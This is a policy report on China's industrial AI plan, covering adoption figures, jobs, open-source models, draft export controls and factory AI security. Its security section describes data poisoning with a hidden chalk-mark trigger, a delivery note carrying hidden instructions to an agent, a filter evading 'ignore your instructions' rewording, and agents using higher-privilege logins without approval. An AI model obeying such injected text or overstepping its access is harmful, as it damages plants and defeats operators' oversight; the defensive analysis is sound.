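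For its catalogue, CAICT chose uses of AI that meet a real business need, suit today's technology and could bring benefits on a large scale. A small manufacturer can use the catalogue's three grades, from ready to copy down to still in development, to see which entries to ignore for now. The plan aims to popularize 500 uses, and listing them doesn't meet that target. Even an entry in the top grade may work in only a few plants.

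State media have blurred this distinction. In October, CCTV reported a catalogue that included uses still in development. By late November, it reported that China had "created" more than 1,000 uses in 20 industries during the year. These were almost certainly the uses in the catalogue.

Nearly half of AI uses are stuck at the pilot stage, according to CAICT's vice-president, Wei Liang. That share may not apply to the catalogue, because it describes AI uses in general and CAICT picked the catalogue's entries for their promise. If it did apply, slightly more than 500 entries would be past the pilot stage, just enough for the target of 500. But the target could be much more demanding than a count of uses suggests. If "popularized" meant adoption by at least 20 unrelated firms, the target would require 10,000 adoptions.

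The cost of adapting a system to each new plant helps explain why so many pilots stall. Suppose an inspection system costs 1.5 million yuan to develop for one plant and saves it 300,000 yuan a year, so it pays for itself in five years. If a second plant with the same savings can reuse 80% of the work, it pays only 300,000 yuan and recovers that in one year. If different machines and data limit reuse to 20%, the second plant pays 1.2 million yuan and needs four years to recover it.

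If the government pays half the cost of the pilot but nothing towards the copies, the pilot pays for itself in two and a half years, and a manager may well approve it. The second plant can reuse little of that work, so its copy still takes four years to pay for itself. Subsidies of this kind would produce many pilots and few copies even if every system worked.

### What the adoption figures count

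MIIT reported in mid-2026 that more than 30% of above-scale manufacturers used AI. In September, the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team, a research centre under MIIT, published more detailed figures in a report on manufacturing. The report put adoption of AI in "key scenarios" at 34.2% for the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points from a year earlier (Ma Shurui and Wang Haiyue, 2026, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*). Another rise of the same size would take it to about 40%.

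Only 10.6% of above-scale manufacturers used large AI models to change how they work. If this rate and the rate for all AI use cover the same firms, about two-thirds of AI users rely on older or smaller systems, such as inspection cameras and programs that forecast demand. These systems often suit a production line better, but the plan's targets for industry models and agents mainly concern large models.

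Sources can define the same figure differently. Ma and Wang give 69.5% as the share of companies that have digitised production, while Shanghai Securities News, citing MIIT, gives it as the share of key processes under numerical control at major industrial firms. If ten firms each had seven of their ten key processes under numerical control, the rate for processes would be 70%, but the rate for firms would be 0% or 100%, depending on how many processes a firm needed to count as digitised. The 34.2% might likewise be a share of firms or of uses.

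An adoption rate also counts a plant with one AI camera the same as a plant that runs entirely on AI. Both the ministry and the research centre have an interest in good news, though the modest figure for large models suggests that they aren't just reporting the highest number available. Outside MIIT, TMTPost's review of listed steelmakers found that the companies reported more AI than they used on their production lines. Any self-reported figure could be too high for the same reason.

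### Small manufacturers

A workshop with annual revenue of 15 million yuan is too small to be counted in the rates for above-scale manufacturers. It also can't join the smart-factory scheme, because even the basic tier is open only to above-scale firms. Such workshops make many of the parts that larger factories assemble, so a car plant with excellent AI may still depend on suppliers who keep their schedules on paper.

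Anhui has "basically" brought digital applications to all its smaller manufacturers, those below the threshold, according to Ma and Wang. This is much less demanding than adopting AI, and accounting software might be enough to count. Anhui is also unusually advanced, ranking fifth in China for AI in key manufacturing uses and seventh for large models.

Officials recognise that small firms need different products. At a press conference in August, vice-minister Xin Guobin promised a campaign to develop service providers and cheap, lightweight solutions that are easy to install, according to Jwview's *工信部：分行业凝练人工智能应用高价值场景* (2026). MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, promised at the smart manufacturing conference in November that large manufacturers would develop software with AI companies, and that suppliers would adapt it to problems many small firms share.

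This division of labour is sensible because the bracket maker doesn't need a research team, but it might pay a monthly fee for a camera system that someone else installs and retrains. The arrangement is less attractive to suppliers, since a hundred small customers can require a hundred site visits, each for a fraction of what one steelworks would pay. Zhou Bowen suggests letting firms use a new technology first and pay for the rights later, which would move some of the risk to the developer.

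A start-up support scheme for small AI firms began in September, according to a headline on Zhejiang Online. It carries out part of measure 12 of the plan, but it helps businesses that sell AI, so small factories would benefit only indirectly, through more choice and lower prices.

### What it could mean for jobs

The smart-factory criteria encourage companies to produce more with fewer people. One of the 21 suggested performance indicators is the rise in output per worker, and none covers employment, pay or retraining. Under the criteria, leading factories should use AI agents to run finance, marketing and other key processes with few or no staff. Replacing people in dangerous work, such as handling hazardous materials or entering confined spaces, keeps them out of harm's way.

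Whether employment falls depends on how fast output grows:

change in jobs = (1 + growth in output) / (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1

China Daily reported that China's industrial output grew 5.3% in the first three quarters of 2026 and that electronics manufacturing grew 15.8%. If AI and other investment raised output per worker by 8%, an industry growing at the average rate would need about 2.5% fewer workers, while electronics makers would need about 7% more. Jobs in steel and cement are more at risk than jobs in electronics because demand for steel and cement is unlikely to grow nearly as fast.

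The economists Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang used household surveys to compare Chinese workers with different levels of exposure to industrial robots, and found that greater exposure reduced employment and hourly pay, especially among less educated workers. This is a reason for concern about factory AI, although AI may affect different people because it also does office and design work. Workers who inspect parts by eye face much the same risk from AI as welders faced from robots ten years ago.

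The provinces are responding to job losses mainly with training. Shanghai plans courses for industrial workers and for engineers who install AI in customers' plants. Baoding, in Hebei, has a national data-labelling base, which creates some new work. These jobs won't necessarily go to the people who lose theirs. For example, a 50-year-old furnace operator in Tangshan is unlikely to become a data labeller in Baoding.

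### Benchmark enterprises and dominant firms

The 1,000 benchmark enterprises are the easiest part of the plan to deliver, because the ministries choose them. CCTV's November progress roundup gives totals for uses, agents and pilot bases, but not for benchmark enterprises. The closest available figure is the roughly 800 factories in the top two smart-factory tiers, which all must use AI. The "excellent" tier grew from just over 500 factories in January to more than 750 in November, or about 25 a month. At that rate, it would pass 1,000 around September 2027.

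The 800 factories must belong to fewer than 800 enterprises, because some enterprises own several. The state electronics group CETC alone has one leading factory and four excellent ones. Officials would need to add other enterprises to reach 1,000. It would be better to choose firms similar to those meant to copy them, because a parts maker with 80 workers can learn more from a rival with 100 than from an aircraft plant.

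China Policy finds that the 151 typical cases on an official 2025 list are concentrated in industries that were already highly automated, such as electronics, cars and steel. State-owned firms like Baosteel and State Grid and industry leaders like Huawei and CATL dominate adoption. They mostly use AI for single tasks such as visual inspection, and less often to connect complex processes.

China Policy treats the focus on single tasks as a limitation. CETC's chairman, Wang Haibo, would probably agree, since he argued in November that AI should be built into the whole production system rather than added on afterward. Integrated systems can save more, but they are harder to copy because they depend on all of a plant's machines and software. For the target of 500 popularized uses, a camera that works on any production line may be more useful than an excellent system that fits only one factory.

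The plan also calls for two or three "ecosystem-dominating" AI companies but names none. Huawei is the most obvious candidate because it sells chips and servers and has a model that Baowu has built on. A useful measure of dominance is how many other companies build on a firm's products. Siemens reports more than 680 partners on its open digital platform, over a third of which have launched several AI applications. CETC reports more than 24,000 business customers, but customers can leave more easily than partners who have written software for a platform.

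Choosing a few dominant companies could reduce duplication, because developers would build on the same systems, but it could also leave factories with little bargaining power. A steelmaker whose agents, models and data all run on one supplier's system would find it very expensive to switch after a price rise.

### Scale, duplication and "involution"

Officials base their case on China's size. Vice-minister Yu Xiaohui calls the country's complete range of industries an important advantage for AI, and Xin says that real uses should drive the technology. China Daily's *China to further prioritize AI-driven manufacturing* (2026) quotes Anhui's Party secretary, Liang Yanshun, as saying that the province's factories make about 190 home appliances a minute. At that rate, they would make about 100 million a year. If AI prevented one defect per 1,000 appliances, it would save about 100,000 a year,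 and a supplier could spread its development costs over a very large number of products.

The argument is sound where factories do similar work, but weaker where each plant needs its own version of a system. Experts cited by CCTV in October listed three problems: companies blindly following trends, duplicated projects, and difficulty reusing successful systems. These problems can make China's size a disadvantage, because more factories can waste more money.

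Chinese officials and commentators use the word "involution" (内卷), which CSET's translators render as "rat race" competition, for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. Many solar-panel makers and carmakers, for example, expanded at the same time, often with local government support, and then cut prices until few of them made money. Industrial AI is vulnerable to similar price cutting. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so a supplier short of revenue may accept almost any price.

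Low prices are good for factories up to a point. The bracket maker wants several suppliers to compete for its order, and some duplication is useful because nobody knows which model will be best. But a supplier that sells below cost to win market share can go bankrupt, leaving its customers with a system that nobody maintains. Cheap pilots also leave suppliers with no money to adapt a product to the next plant.

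The plan addresses rat-race competition directly in one sentence in its last part, under which officials are to guide enterprises towards "complementary advantages". It doesn't set out who should specialise in what, or how an official would persuade a province to give up its own steel model. The shared datasets, public platform for models and graded catalogue may do more good, because they make it easier to find out what already exists. Competition officials have stronger tools, and in September the market regulator promised strict action against companies that lead malicious price-cutting, according to a headline on Qianlong, a Beijing news site. But punishing low prices won't help much if local governments keep paying for more suppliers than the market can support.

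Targets based on counts make this worse. A province that has to report ten leading models has a reason to fund ten, even if a neighbour's model would do. A subsidy for each successful copy would work better. Shanghai could take the 20 million yuan it offers for one model manufacturer and instead give 200 small firms 100,000 yuan each to install a system that already works, paying only after the system had run for a year. This would give the city much better evidence that AI can spread, though it would have fewer showcase factories.

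### The policy MIIT is drafting

Wang Weiming announced on 20 October 2026 that MIIT was drafting new measures for "next-generation smart manufacturing", China Daily reported. Basic and advanced smart factories would strengthen their digital systems and networks and apply AI in research, production, operations and after-sales service. Excellent and leading factories would explore new system designs and ways of producing goods.

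That would be new for the lower two tiers, because the 2025 criteria set no minimum for AI in either. If MIIT adds one, the count of more than 60,000 basic factories could become a measure of AI adoption, but the requirement could also lead thousands of firms to install a chatbot just to keep their title. MIIT could reduce that risk by asking for before-and-after figures on defects, energy or delivery times, which are already among the scheme's suggested indicators, and by having someone other than the factory check them.

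## Building an open-source ecosystem and working abroad

The plan's goals for 2027 include a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. Free models make it cheaper for small manufacturers to try AI, and they help Chinese developers find users abroad. Another of the plan's aims is for companies to sell more industrial AI abroad. In October 2026, however, the Ministry of Commerce, one of the eight bodies that issued the plan, proposed export controls that would cover some of the most capable Chinese models.

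### Open weights and full open source

Most models that people call open source are **open-weight** models, whose developers publish the weights, the parameters that determine a model's answers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls a model "open" if anyone can download, use and modify its weights for free. It notes that many people would also expect the training data and training code before calling a model open source, but few developers publish them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, takes a middle position. Its 2024 AI definition requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system.

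| What the developer offers | What the bracket maker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Access through a website or app | Ask questions for as long as the supplier keeps the service running |
| Weights | Run the model on its own server, fine-tune it, and keep using it if the supplier closes |
| Weights, training code and training data | Also check whether the model ever learned about pressed metal, and train it again |

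Open weights are enough for most factories, since few could afford to retrain a large model. Researchers who want to know why a model misreads fault reports would also need its training data.

### What measure 16 orders

In measure 16, the ministries call for open-source communities, where developers share adapted models and report faults, and for projects covering models, datasets and agents. Datasets will probably be the hardest to get, because steelmakers that won't share furnace records with a consortium are even less likely to publish them.

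The ministries also want cloud companies and AI service providers to work with these communities. A factory without AI engineers can do little with a model's weights alone, but a cloud company can run the model and a service provider can connect it to the plant's data. The plan also promotes tours of university campuses to find more developers. According to CSET's editors, the OpenAtom Foundation, a nonprofit set up by Chinese technology companies and banks, has run such tours since 2023.

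Measure 16 also calls for licences written for AI. Ordinary software licences deal mainly with copying and changing code. They leave open whether a user may train a second model on the first one's answers, or whether a factory must publish a version it has fine-tuned on its own records. DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang. That licence allows almost any use, including commercial use, if the copyright notice stays in place. In 2025, Moonshot AI added a condition for its Kimi K2 model that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

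The bracket maker will never reach either limit, but a large software supplier might. A supplier that combines five models may have to check five sets of conditions. A common Chinese licence would save work if foreign developers accepted it too. One precedent is the Mulan licence, which Chinese developers wrote for ordinary software and the Open Source Initiative approved in 2020.

MIIT's leaders repeated their support for open models during 2026. In July, vice-minister Ke Jixin promised to offer the world high-performance open-source models, the STAR Market Daily reported. In September, his colleague Xin Guobin listed open-source foundation models among the priorities for smart manufacturing, according to China Daily. The companies pay for most of the open-source work, so it depends heavily on whether they keep releasing their models.

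### Why give a model away, and why stop

Open-source models suit the government's aims because one company can pay to train a model that thousands of factories then adapt. A downloaded model also keeps working if a foreign supplier withdraws, which is a concern in China because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. In that sense, open weights are part of the "secure and reliable supply" that the plan is meant to achieve.

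Free models also bring influence abroad, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes as a long-standing aim of Beijing's support for open AI. A foreign developer who builds on Alibaba's Qwen learns its tools, reports its faults and may later rent Alibaba's servers. If enough developers do this, the model's file formats and ways of calling tools can become common practice before any standards committee considers them.

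Open release makes it harder for a company to recover its costs. Suppose a model costs 2 yuan per million tokens to run, and its developer needs to charge 3 yuan to pay for training. A cloud company that downloads the weights can charge 2.20 yuan and still make a profit. The developer could keep its best model closed and release an older one, or write a licence that requires large cloud companies to pay.

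Investors may add to the pressure. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October. Both investors will presumably want a return. Baidu released the weights of several ERNIE 4.5 models in 2025 but has since kept ERNIE 5.0 closed.

The chip shortage, however, gives Chinese developers a reason to release their models openly. A developer with too few chips to serve foreign customers can let them run the model on their own chips and still gain users and a reputation.

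### How to tell whether China leads

The possible measures of a "globally leading" ecosystem can give different answers.

| Measure | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Developers' interest | A server that fetches the model at every restart counts many times |
| Adapted versions | Whether others build on the model | Many are near-copies that nobody uses |
| Test scores | Ability on a set of tasks | Developers can train a model for well-known tests |
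| Hosting sites | Who controls distribution | A large site may host mostly foreign models |
| Use in products | Whether the model does paid work | Sellers often don't disclose which model is inside |

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main international site for open models, in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16% for American developers. These figures are more than a year old, and a gap of about one percentage point is small for a country that wants to lead.

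China is weaker in hosting models. Chinese developers reach foreign users through Hugging Face, an American platform that the US government could regulate. DeepSeek, for example, published V4-Pro's weights there. China has blocked the site since 2023, so engineers in Chinese factories mostly use domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Chinese models are the most capable that anyone can download. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to them. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, about half as many as the largest Chinese models, but size alone is a poor measure of a model's quality.

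The best closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are still some months ahead of the Chinese open ones. Many buyers will accept a weaker model if it is cheap enough. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. If that is the cost per attempt, Ergo cost about one-eighth as much per completed task. Chinese developers have won foreign customers by offering weaker models at lower prices, and they now face American competition.

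Downloads and test scores don't show whether open models are useful in factories. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. It would barely fit on a server with eight H200 chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes of the fast memory the model needs, and the bracket maker can't afford that server. Smaller open models matter more for most plants. The number of factories that run one every day would be a better measure of the plan's progress than download rankings.

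### The draft export controls of 16 October

China has long kept a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce's announcement, invited comments until 15 November. Starting immediately and until the final list takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or transfers control of the business that owns it to a foreign buyer.

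The draft has two sets of tests for large models, the first of which concerns training data. Chinese law has two grades of sensitive data, "important" and the higher grade, "core". The ministries would ban the export of models trained on core data and restrict the export of those trained on important data, whatever the models' size. An expert quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) speaks of a ban on "core large models", which could be misread as a ban on exporting China's best models.

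The second set concerns capability. A model needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The first condition is much harder to meet than the second. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

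Many of today's largest models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If a model with 2 trillion parameters uses 50 billion at a time and is trained on 30 trillion tokens, training takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one-eleventh of the limit. The model would still need a licence because of its size. Nanfengchuang lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as models above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is in the top ten.

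The draft also requires a licence for agents that meet any of several performance tests. One is breaking a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on each step. This standard is not very high, since an agent with a 90% success rate per step and no second attempts would finish a 20-step job only about 12% of the time. Other tests are coordinating at least 60 agents and choosing reliably among at least 200 outside tools. Agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work face a ban if they pass the performance tests. The draft also restricts designs for some AI chips and the high-speed links in large computing clusters, and it bans the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code.

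### Exemptions and automatic licences

The controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Future open releases can get automatic licences, according to the summary of 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Xinhua reported that the ministry describes these as approval on filing. The licences would also be available for Chinese-run computing centres abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

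Suppose a Chinese supplier wants to sell a restricted model to a steelworks in Indonesia. The treatment depends on how it delivers the model:

| Delivery | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The steelworks uses it through an app, a website or a software connection (API) | Outside the controls |
| A slimmed-down version runs on a device in the plant | Outside the controls |
| The full model runs on the supplier's own cloud abroad | An export, but it can get an automatic licence |
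| The full model runs on the steelworks' servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| The supplier publishes the weights for everyone | An export with an automatic licence |

Under the draft, publishing the model's weights would be easier than installing the model for one customer. Once the weights were public, the steelworks could download them itself. This gives companies some reason to release models openly, which helps the plan. But open release doesn't work for an industry model whose value lies in private furnace data. If officials classified any of that data as important, even a small model would need a licence. The plan encourages companies to combine their data and sell the resulting models abroad, but under the draft, combining the data could make those sales more difficult.

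Officials had considered tougher rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports closed-door talks from June 2026 on options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters found in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies reportedly warned that tight controls would reduce the use of Chinese AI abroad. Two lawyers involved in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster, that the October text reflected many of the companies' concerns. They now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

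Yuyuan Tantian also reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Stan's headline says the two companies "clear" the controls, which is a little strong, because under the temporary rules companies submit information, and the announcement doesn't mention approval. Two leading developers completed the process within a week, so it didn't block open releases, at least in its first days.

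### What the draft means for the open-source goal

Supporters see the draft as routine. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that other countries also control technology exports and that the list keeps foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export.

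Catherine Thorbecke is more doubtful in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its models, though it isn't doing so now, and that the foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on them could suffer even more than China's own industry.

The top-ten condition makes Thorbecke's concern well founded. If China leads the world in open models, its best models will be in the top ten, so each new release will need a licence. The licence is automatic for now, but officials could make it discretionary without changing the list of technologies. Many foreign developers would then want a second supplier.

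Foreign users wouldn't lose the models they already have, because nobody can recall weights from thousands of computers around the world. Gradient Flow doesn't expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it advises against assuming that every future release will be available. A foreign factory that uses a Chinese model can keep a copy and test an alternative such as Ergo or Large 4 on its own tasks. The copy will keep working, but it will fall behind newer models, possibly within a few months at the current pace of AI progress.

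### Selling industrial AI abroad

Measure 20 of the plan is meant to help companies sell abroad. The ministries want them to adapt AI products to each country, and promise overseas versions of the In-Depth Tour, in which AI suppliers visit factories. Industry groups are to help with testing and certification.

A Chinese company that sells inspection cameras to a parts maker in Thailand would have to translate the screens, train local staff and retrain the model on local steel. Europe has stricter legal requirements. The European Union's new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components that use self-learning software. A camera that only rejects scratched brackets probably wouldn't need this assessment, but one that stops a press when it detects a hand might. Help with such rules could be more useful to a small supplier than a place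 on a trade delegation.

Politics affects sales too. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's response to Washington. Sanctions can deter buyers in other countries who also do business with American firms. Some governments, including Australia's, have banned DeepSeek's products from official devices since 2025. These bans mostly reflect worries about data going to China, so a supplier that runs an open model on the customer's own servers may find it easier to sell than one that offers an app.

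### Foreign investment and the Manus case

The other half of measure 20 is meant to bring foreign money into Chinese AI and encourage foreign-owned companies to develop generative AI in China. In 2026, the government also showed that there are limits to the foreign involvement it will accept.

Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, Nanfengchuang reports. Chinese officials opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the NDRC's investment security office banned the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August, Manus announced that the deal was over and that the company was operating independently again.

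The two positions can be consistent, because a foreign company that builds a research centre in Shanghai adds to China's AI industry, while one that buys a Chinese-developed product may take that product out of the country. The Manus decision applied to a company that had already moved abroad. Foreign investors often make their money by selling a start-up to a larger company, so they now have less reason to invest in start-ups whose likely buyers are American. The October registration rule also covers such sales, because it applies when a foreign company takes control of the technology's owner.

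### The BRICS centre, a new organisation and standards

In measure 21, the ministries promise to discuss AI in international groups including the G20, APEC and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. They also want a "high quality" China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation. President Xi Jinping had already announced the centre at the BRICS summit in October 2024, so the task is to make it useful. Factories in Brazil or South Africa using a system the centre helped them find would be much stronger evidence of that than a list of meetings.

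The largest step in 2026, which the plan doesn't mention, came in July, when China presented the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and focus on infrastructure and skills in developing countries. Xi again described AI as a public good and supported open source. The heads of Chinese AI labs reported no government pressure to close their models, though Asia Society suspects that the consensus for openness is less durable than they think.

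The commerce ministry also promises members of the new organisation easier terms under the export controls for technology they need for training, sharing and making rules. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's approach with American controls that sort countries into camps, and calls the Chinese standards non-discriminatory. Easier terms for members weaken that contrast, but they also give developing countries a practical reason to join, especially those that want to run a restricted model on their own servers.

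Membership could help China with international standards, which the plan encourages companies to work on. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a draft standard usually passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only 36 countries voted for or against, all of them participating countries, China would need 27 votes, because ten against would block the draft. Friendly countries can add to those votes only if their standards bodies take part in the relevant committee, which requires engineers and money. Training those engineers might increase China's influence more than another declaration of support, and would also help the countries that received the training.

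## Keeping industrial AI safe and secure

Measures 18 and 19 of the plan deal with two risks of industrial AI. The model may make a mistake, or somebody may trick it. A Thai parts maker that buys a Chinese AI system takes on the same risks as a steelworks in Hebei. The measures cover both risks with the word 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security" and also appears in the plan's goal of secure supply.

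### One word for accidents and attacks

CSET's translator renders the word as "safety", "security" or both, depending on the context. In Appendix 1 it often refers to protection from accidents, which AI should help provide. Cameras should spot dangerous conduct in food factories, and models should monitor oilfields and chemical plants. Measures 18 and 19 deal with risks from AI itself. Most of the technologies they list are for stopping attackers, for example by detecting deepfakes, protecting training data or recognising inputs designed to mislead a model. The main accidental fault on the list is hallucination, meaning false output that looks plausible. Neither measure mentions robots hitting workers. This may be partly because the Ministry of Emergency Management, which supervises workplace safety, isn't one of the eight bodies that issued the plan.

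Safety and security can conflict. A cybersecurity team may want a furnace's control screen to lock after three wrong passwords, while a safety engineer wants any operator to be able to shut the furnace down at once. If a firm leaves both to its IT department, operators could end up unable to shut the furnace down quickly.

### How a factory's AI can fail

| Risk | Example in a plant | Main remedy in the plan |
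|---|---|---|
| False output | A maintenance assistant gives the wrong tightening force for a bolt | Regular tests for hallucination, accuracy and robustness |
| Poisoned training data | Someone relabels photographs of scratched steel as good | Data checks, access limits and checks on suppliers |
| Misleading input | Hidden text in a delivery note tells an agent to accept the wrong steel | Filters on input and output |
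| Leaked process data | An engineer pastes a furnace recipe into a public chatbot | Grading data by sensitivity |
| Wrong command | An agent sets a press too low and breaks the die | Output filters and control-system security |

The ministries also want firms to share information about risks and to improve their ethics review, which could help with all five.

Tests can miss errors, and their results can become outdated. If a maintenance assistant answers 300 test questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1%. If staff asked it 500 questions a day, about five answers would be wrong. Appendix 2 calls for tests "at regular intervals", but a supplier may update the model the week after a test. Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at CAICT, recommends testing again after every major update and whenever a model gets new tools or wider permissions.

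Poisoned data is hard to find by sampling. Delong Steel labelled 200,000 photographs for its strip inspection. If an attacker changed 200 of the labels, or 0.1%, a random check of 1,000 would miss them all about 37% of the time. The attacker could also choose photographs that share a small chalk mark, so that the model learns to pass any scratched strip with that mark. The model would still do well on ordinary test images. Controlling who can change the labels and recording every change is a better defence than checking afterwards.

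Filters work better on numbers than on words. China Youth Daily reports that Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, considers AI agents clever but naive and very easy to mislead. Agents take instructions in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to set firm limits. An input filter may block "ignore your instructions" but miss a politer version of the same request. A range check on a press setting avoids this problem because it compares a number with fixed limits.

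To prevent leaks, a firm first has to decide which data matters. The bracket maker might allow public manuals in any chatbot, restrict customers' drawings to approved services and keep its die designs on its own servers. It also depends on its suppliers' security, which it should check under Appendix 2. A small firm can't inspect a large cloud company, so it will have to rely on certificates and contract terms.

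The plan offers the least protection against wrong commands. None of its security articles requires a person to approve an AI agent's action or an independent device to limit it. On 6 November 2026, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute included unauthorised action in a list of ten risks from agents. People's Daily Online reported that an agent may find a login with greater access and continue without asking the user. It can then delete data or send instructions without any record of approval.

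### Separate networks and automatic cut-offs

In July 2026, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed two engineering safeguards for this. Both are meant to limit the damage when a model fails.

One safeguard is to keep the network that runs the machines separate from the network that runs the AI. In the bracket plant, the press's controller, sensors and emergency stop would be on the control network, and the agent would be on the AI network. A gateway between them could let readings out but accept only a few kinds of instruction. It would pass on the agent's request to lower the press by 0.1 millimetres but refuse a request for 5 millimetres, whether the cause was a hallucination, a hidden message or a stolen password.

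The strictest version lets data out but blocks anything from coming in. That suits a model that only predicts breakdowns, but it rules out the self-adjusting machines that measure 9 promotes. Each instruction the plant allows through the gateway makes the AI more useful but also gives attackers another possible way to interfere.

Separation also gives plants time to make repairs. Many can update their controllers only during a planned shutdown. If shutdowns come every 90 days, a newly found flaw stays open for 45 days on average. Attackers may need much less time than that. At a security conference reported by Economic Daily in July, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that models such as Anthropic's Mythos find flaws about 100 times faster than before, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Zhou sells protection against such attacks, but flaws are clearly becoming faster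 and less expensive to find.

The other safeguard is a cut-off (熔断) in the computers beside the machines. A simple program monitors the model and disconnects it if, for example, it takes longer than 200 milliseconds to respond or produces three settings in a row outside the permitted range. The machine then goes back to its older control program.

Suppose a production line has ten AI modules that each work 99.5% of the time, and the line stops if any of them fails. The line would be down for about 4.9% of the time, or 70 minutes a day. If cut-offs kept 95% of the failures from stopping the line, it would be down for less than four minutes a day.

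This works only if the plant has a safe fallback. A press can stop, but a hot cement kiln has to keep turning or it will bend. The cement plant therefore has to maintain the old control program and keep operators who know how to use it, even after the model has worked well for years. Cut-offs also miss errors that stay within the model's limits. If a model sets every press 0.05 millimetres too low, for example, only measuring the finished brackets will reveal the problem.

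Hu makes a related point that telling an agent not to go online is not enough, and the network itself should prevent it. She also wants human confirmation and an outside check before an agent operates production equipment. Confirmation requests need to be limited, though, because an operator who gets 200 in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, on top of other work, and will soon approve them by habit. Asking only about large or unusual changes would give operators more time to consider each one.

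### What became of measures 18 and 19

Measure 19 calls for standards on grading AI by risk, evaluating it and responding to emergencies, along with guidelines for reporting risks. Most of what appeared in 2026 was advice or early drafts.

In January, the national cybersecurity standards committee, one of the five standards groups named in the plan, circulated a draft practice guide on the secure use of AI. In September, officials released version 3.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers AI in general. Economic Daily describes it as combining risk classification, technical responses and broader governance. By October, MIIT had asked for comments on a list of proposed industry standards, which according to DoNews included AI safety governance, agent interfaces, and security for applications that use MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools. These were proposals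 to start writing standards, so finished ones may not arrive until well into 2027.

Jiangsu has produced guidance closer to what a factory manager needs. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Formulates New Guidelines for AI Application Security in the Manufacturing Sector* (2026) describes 60 cases with solutions: nine at entry level, 20 at basic level and 31 at advanced level. The bracket maker could start with the nine entry-level cases and ignore the rest until it lets AI control a machine. Companies are writing guidance too, including China Mobile, which published a security solution for industrial AI in June. This fits the plan's call for industry-specific solutions.

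Under measure 18, officials are to implement a set of ethics management measures, which MIIT had published in draft in August 2025. In July 2026, vice-minister Ke Jixin promised a pilot programme for AI ethics review, STAR Market Daily reported. In a factory, reviewers might check whether a camera installed to inspect welds will also be used to rate the welders. Trial rules from 2023 already require outside experts to review the development of highly autonomous decision systems that pose risks to safety or health. An agent that runs a furnace could well fall under those rules.

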